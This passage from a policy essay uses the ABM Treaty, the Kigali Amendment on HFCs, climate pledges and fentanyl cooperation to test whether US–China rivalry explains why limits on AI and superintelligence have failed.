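Mutual distrust and fear of falling behind do not always prevent rivals from agreeing to binding limits. The ABM Treaty is the clearest example. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it during the Vietnam War, in which they backed opposite sides, even though undetected cheating could have threatened either country's survival. The strong version of the race explanation is therefore false as a general claim about rivals. Its defenders can still argue that AI is different, but they then have to explain which difference prevents agreement, and the best candidate is the difficulty of verifying compliance.

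The Cold War record doesn't refute that narrower claim. When neither superpower could verify limits on a valuable capability, they left it out of the treaty or failed to agree, as with underground tests in 1963 and multiple warheads in 1972. The ban on biological weapons is an exception only because Washington placed little value on them and Moscow kept making them. Rivalry and poor verification might well be enough to prevent a treaty setting a red line on superintelligence, but they would not explain the absence of prohibitions that require little sacrifice.

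Rivals can also help each other without a treaty or inspections. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing it did not require trusting Moscow, because a stolen Soviet weapon or an accidental launch would have endangered Americans too. For the same reason, the researchers suggest sharing methods for keeping AI under control.

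Verification becomes the main obstacle only once governments want an agreement. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that one has to ask whether adversaries will negotiate at all before asking how to enforce an agreement. In the 1960s, Washington and Moscow spent years arguing about how many inspections were enough. The Trump administration, by contrast, rejected international control of AI outright, and better inspections would not have answered that objection.

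## US–China cooperation on climate, HFCs and fentanyl

The record of the United States and China outside AI suggests that they can cooperate, at least when neither expects to lose much ground. They may still be worse at agreeing on binding treaties than Washington and Moscow were during the Cold War. Since 2013 they have helped create a binding treaty on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerant gases that warm the climate. They have also made joint promises on climate change and worked together against the trade in fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that has killed hundreds of thousands of Americans. The HFC treaty has held through every crisis so far, but the two countries' direct cooperation on climate and fentanyl has stopped and restarted.

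### From a sentence in California to a binding treaty

Manufacturers adopted HFCs to replace refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but most trap hundreds or thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. By 2016 global HFC consumption was growing by 10–15% a year, according to *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft briefing from the UN Environment Programme.

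The obvious way to limit HFCs was through the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that had phased out older refrigerants. China had resisted this, preferring the UN climate treaties, which placed the main duties on rich countries. It changed its position in June 2013, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping met at Sunnylands in California. *China's Shifting Stance on Hydrofluorocarbons* (Hart, 2013) recorded within days that the two leaders had agreed to use "the expertise and institutions of the Montreal Protocol" to phase down HFCs. The White House's *United States and China Agree to Work Together on Phase Down* (2013) estimated that a global phase-down could prevent emissions equivalent to some 90 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050.

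Like the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, the pledge had no legal force, but it named a forum that could make binding rules. That September, the two presidents agreed that a contact group there should consider an amendment to the protocol, together with financial and technological support, according to the White House's *United States and China Reach Agreement on Phase Down of HFCs* (2013). Delegates adopted the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016, after an all-night session and seven years of negotiations.

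The Kigali Amendment gives countries different deadlines, which UNEP's *Annex F* sets out. The cuts apply to both production and consumption.

| | Richer countries, including the United States | Most developing countries, including China | Ten hot countries, including India and Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years that set the HFC baseline | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| Freeze | None | 2024 | 2028 |
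| First cut | 10% in 2019 | 10% in 2029 | 10% in 2032 |
| Further cuts | 40% in 2024, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034 | 30% in 2035, 50% in 2040 | 20% in 2037, 30% in 2042 |
| Final cut | 85% in 2036 | 80% in 2045 | 85% in 2047 |

Each baseline also includes part of the country's earlier allowance for HCFCs, the refrigerants that HFCs were replacing. Russia and four other former Soviet republics have a slightly easier start than the other countries in the first group.

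Under the amendment, the United States must cut its HFCs to 30% of its baseline by 2029, while China must cut only to 90%. China, the world's largest HFC producer, had no limit on its output before 2024, and anything it produced in 2020–2022 raised its baseline. Beijing could therefore accept the amendment without fearing that it would lock in another country's lead, which was its objection to proposals to slow AI. An AI slowdown with a similar schedule would first give China several years to catch up, and Washington would be unlikely to agree to that.

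China deposited its acceptance of the amendment on 17 June 2021, according to the United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2021), and the amendment took effect for China that September. Stausholm (2021) reported that the United States had only begun its own process by then. US senators clearly had the rivalry in mind, as they first voted 96 to 0 to have the administration seek an end to China's status as a developing country under the protocol. They still approved the amendment in September 2022, by 69 votes to 27.

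The United States completed its ratification of the Kigali Amendment on 31 October 2022, the same month it imposed its first broad controls on AI chips for China. This shows that both governments were willing to bind themselves when the rivalry was already intense. It does not prove that they could have negotiated the amendment in 2022, because diplomats had done so when relations were better.

### Why the HFC treaty worked

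Substitutes existed for many, but not all, uses of HFCs. American companies such as Honeywell and Chemours made some of these substitutes and lobbied for the amendment because it would create a market for them. Congress had already ordered an 85% phase-down by 2036 in a law that Donald Trump signed in December 2020. In AI, by contrast, most industry lobbying opposed new rules, and a company that gave up building superintelligence would have no equivalent product to sell.

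The Montreal Protocol also has a fund through which richer countries pay for poorer ones to comply. By mid-2026 it had approved first-stage HFC plans for 91 countries, at a cost of about $172 million. The money pays for things like training technicians and converting factories, so poorer countries that sign get something in return.

Trade rules give countries another reason to join. The United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* gives 1 January 2033 as the date from which members must restrict trade in HFCs with countries that have not joined. As 173 of the protocol's 198 parties have now ratified the amendment, a producer outside it could lose most of its foreign customers. A government that holds out while others show restraint would gain in an ordinary race, but under these rules it loses, and its losses grow with membership. Emmanuel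 Macron's proposal at the Bridgetown summit to make market access depend on accepting AI safety principles relies on the same incentive.

Compliance is also fairly easy to check. Governments report how much they produce, import and export, and others can compare those figures with their own trade records. Scientists can also measure the gases in the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical the protocol had banned, were rising. Measurements in South Korea and Japan then traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. Scientists could detect the problem without anyone inspecting a Chinese factory, but training a banned AI model would leave no such trace in the air.

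UNEP found that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. All but one of the richer countries met their first targets, and almost all the developing countries in China's group met the freeze, though the hardest cuts are still to come. Production in developing countries began to fall before their limits applied. This early fall may be less impressive than it looks, because countries had a reason to produce a lot in the baseline years and less reason afterwards.

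### Climate promises and the suspension of August 2022

Cutting carbon dioxide emissions costs far more than changing refrigerants, and American politicians worried that it would put the United States at a disadvantage to China long before they had similar worries about AI. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that bound the United States without also binding developing countries.

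Obama and Xi partly met that objection in Beijing in November 2014, when they announced national targets together. The United States would cut its emissions to 26–28% below the 2005 level by 2025, and China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. The announcement helped other countries reach the Paris Agreement a year later. That treaty obliges its members to submit targets but not to meet them, partly because the US Senate would not have approved binding ones. At the Glasgow climate conference in November 2021, the United States and China promised to cooperate on methane and set up a working group.

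The group had achieved little when Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. On 5 August China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2022) announced eight countermeasures. It cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended the climate talks and cooperation on drug control, transnational crime, legal assistance and the repatriation of illegal immigrants.

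Linkage means making cooperation on one issue depend on conduct in another. Beijing responded to Pelosi's visit by withdrawing cooperation that Washington wanted, including on climate and drugs. The list covered top priorities of the Biden administration, according to The Diplomat's *China suspends military dialogues, climate change talks with US* (2022). In Hou's *China suspends climate talks with US* (2022), a senior climate expert defended the suspension, arguing that any cooperation between the two countries requires political trust.

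Five days after China suspended climate talks with the United States, Foreign Ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin said it would still "actively participate in international and multilateral cooperation" on climate change, according to CGTN's *China's suspension of climate change talks with U.S. is a legitimate countermeasure* (2022). He repeated China's targets of peaking emissions by 2030 and reaching carbon neutrality by 2060. He also complained about American sanctions on Chinese solar companies, so climate policy also involved industrial competition.

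Biden and Xi agreed to resume the climate talks that November. A year later their envoys issued a second Sunnylands statement, which covered climate in general, revived the working group and backed the goal of tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030. In November 2024 Jake Sullivan still listed climate, counternarcotics and AI as areas of progress "where our interests align" (White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024)).

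Trump then ended most of the cooperation. On his first day back in office he ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement, and the withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026. That same month he ordered the country out of the underlying UN climate convention. China stayed in both and promised to cut its emissions by 7–10% from their peak by 2035. Trump has complained for years that climate agreements favour China, but he has also called climate change a hoax, and has said much the same of the idea that AI would take over. The change of president ended American participation altogether, while the Taiwan crisis had only interrupted the climate talks for a few months.

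### Fentanyl

Until 2019 Chinese suppliers mailed fentanyl directly to American buyers. China had banned fentanyl and many related drugs individually, so chemists could alter a molecule slightly and sell the new version legally until regulators banned it too. Xi promised Trump in December 2018 to close this gap, and from 1 May 2019 China controlled the whole class of fentanyl-related substances. The new rule defined the class by chemical structure, so it covered variants that nobody had made yet.

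American officials reported that direct shipments of fentanyl from China fell to almost nothing soon after the ban, which the United States had requested. But Chinese companies began to supply precursors, the chemicals used to make fentanyl, to criminal groups in Mexico, which made the drug and smuggled it into the United States. The trade had shifted to chemicals the ban did not cover, much as the nuclear competition shifted to warheads after SALT I. Precursors are also harder to police because many have legal uses. American deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, rose from about 36,000 in 2019 to about 74,000 in 2022.

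China suspended its cooperation on drugs in August 2022, when US fentanyl deaths were near their peak, and resumed it in November 2023, after Biden and Xi met at Woodside. In return, the United States removed a forensic institute of China's Ministry of Public Security from an export control list, where it had put the institute in 2020 over human rights abuses in Xinjiang. China warned its chemical companies about the fentanyl trade and, in 2024, put three more precursors under control.

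Trump used threats instead. In February 2025 he imposed a 10% tariff on Chinese goods over fentanyl and soon doubled it. When he met Xi in Busan, South Korea, that October, he agreed to cut it back to 10% in return for action on precursors. In November China began requiring licences to export 13 precursor chemicals to the United States, Mexico and Canada. The rule covers only those three countries, so traffickers could try to send the chemicals through another.

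China tightened its controls further even after the fentanyl tariffs in this bargain ended. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the emergency powers law behind the tariffs did not let the president impose tariffs at all, and the government stopped collecting them four days later (Mondaq's *US Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (2026)). In May, shortly after Trump's visit to Beijing, China added three more precursors to its controls. The Spokesman-Review's *China restricts chemical exports to U.S. in fentanyl crackdown* described drug enforcement as one of the few areas of successful diplomacy between the two countries.

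The pressure may still have mattered, because Beijing still had good reason to keep Trump satisfied. He had replaced the tariffs with a temporary 10% tariff on most imports from all countries, and by July his administration was racing to rebuild its "tariff wall", according to ABC News' *Trump administration races to rebuild US tariff wall* (2026).

Police cooperation was active in the second half of 2026. In August a court in Wuhan sentenced a father and son to six years and five and a half years for organising the illegal sale of 123 batches of controlled chemicals, in a case that began with an American tip in 2023 (Xinhua's *Chinese court sentences men in case solved through China-U.S. counternarcotics cooperation* (2026)). The same month Chinese police arrested 21 people after the United States passed on information about two suspects. Their chemicals went into synthetic cannabinoids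 for American prison inmates, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026). A Chinese official told reporters in June that the two countries' agencies had also worked together on money laundering, illegal online content and drug-testing methods (Global Times' *Chinese authorities solve multiple drug cases based on US-provided intelligence* (2026)).

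These accounts come from Chinese state media, which have an interest in presenting China as helpful. Trump was also positive, claiming in Shenzhen that the flow of fentanyl by sea had fallen by 97%, according to Anews' *Trump touts outstanding personal relationship with Xi at meeting in Shenzhen, China* (2026). Even if that is right, the total may have fallen much less, because most fentanyl enters by land from Mexico. American deaths from synthetic opioids fell by about a third in 2024. Some researchers suspect a supply shortage, to which Chinese action may have contributed, but there are several other possible causes.

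### Why Kigali held and the talks did not

| | HFCs | Climate | Fentanyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding? | Yes, with dated limits | Joint statements are not; Paris does not bind countries to meet their targets | Cooperation is voluntary, though Chinese law binds Chinese sellers |
| Cost to relative power | Small, with later deadlines for China | Potentially large, but each country chose its own targets | Very small |
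| Ease of checking | Fairly easy, through trade records and air samples | Moderate, through energy statistics and satellites | Easier for finished drugs than for precursors with legal uses |
| What the two sides traded | Later deadlines for China in return for binding limits | Matching announcements | Removal from an export control list, then lower tariffs |
| Did it survive a crisis? | Yes, including those of 2022 and 2025 | No, China suspended the talks in 2022 and the US later withdrew | Not in 2022, but it continued through the chip disputes of 2026 |

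China gave up less by helping American police with fentanyl than by limiting its world-leading HFC industry, yet it suspended the police cooperation. How much China had to give up therefore does not explain why cooperation continued on HFCs but not on fentanyl.

A better explanation is that fentanyl was overwhelmingly an American problem, so China could punish Washington with almost no harm to itself. It could not leave the Kigali Amendment as easily, because its obligations were to all the other members, including the developing countries whose support it wants, and leaving would eventually have put its exports at risk. This fits Wang's distinction between bilateral talks and multilateral cooperation.

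Kigali also depends less on continuing goodwill than joint investigations do. Once a government has ratified it and written the limits into national law, officials issue quotas and companies plan their factories around them, whether or not the presidents are speaking. A joint investigation stops as soon as one side no longer answers, and so would the AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026. In 2022, during a crisis that made military accidents more likely, Beijing cancelled talks between the two militaries meant to prevent them. It could do the same with the AI channel.

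China had little to suspend under the Kigali Amendment during the 2022 crisis, because its first limit on HFCs began only in 2024. The trade war of 2025 was a harder test, with American tariffs on Chinese goods above 100% for several weeks, but neither country left the amendment. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States out of 66 international organisations and agreements, but not out of Kigali. His administration had proposed looser deadlines for some equipment that uses HFCs, but Congress had written the phase-down itself into law.

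A treaty with many members can still lose one when that country's government changes, as the Paris Agreement lost the United States. The Kigali Amendment on HFCs had industry support and a domestic law that a president could not repeal alone. An AI treaty would need similar support to survive a change of president.

### Does it matter that none of these decides who leads?

Defenders of the race explanation can reply that these cases are irrelevant. Replacing HFCs in air conditioners does not weaken China's navy, and neither country expects to become the dominant power by selling fentanyl precursors. AI may determine which of them has the stronger economy and military, so the two countries could cooperate on all these problems and still refuse every limit on AI.

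The Kigali Amendment on refrigerants is weak evidence that a ban on superintelligence was within reach. The race explanation predicts that rivals will accept limits that require them to give up little, and the amendment fits that prediction.

The AI prohibitions that required little sacrifice would not have decided which country leads in AI, so rivalry over leadership does not explain why they failed. The likelier reason is that the Kigali Amendment on HFCs had an existing treaty to build on, a fund, substitute chemicals and companies that wanted the rule, while the proposed AI bans had few of these advantages.

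The two governments have sometimes included their technological competition in negotiations. As part of the 2025 trade truce, Washington was to hold off on new technology restrictions in return for a steady flow of critical minerals from China, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails 'great' ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*. Each side thus agreed to limit its use of its strongest leverage over the other's technology industry. The arrangement worked badly, as American officials complained that fewer minerals were arriving than expected, and the United States issued its new rule on remote access to chips a year later. The arrangement also covered only the measures each country took against the other and did not limit the technology either could build. The race explanation therefore still mostly holds for capabilities that might decide the competition.

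In Shenzhen, three days after officials filed the chip rule, Xi praised the cooperation on drugs and said the two countries could deepen it, Xinhua reported. He did not link the two issues as Beijing had in 2022. But China may have been protecting its relationship with Trump. The Straits Times article *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, as saying that Beijing needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls".

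Linking AI to other disputes could obstruct an agreement even if neither side feared falling behind under it. Suppose the United States wanted a ban on some dangerous use of AI more than China did. China could ask for something in return, as it did over fentanyl, and the obvious request would be looser export controls on advanced chips. The Biden administration refused to discuss those controls in Geneva. If the United States would not loosen them in exchange for a ban, the ban could fail.
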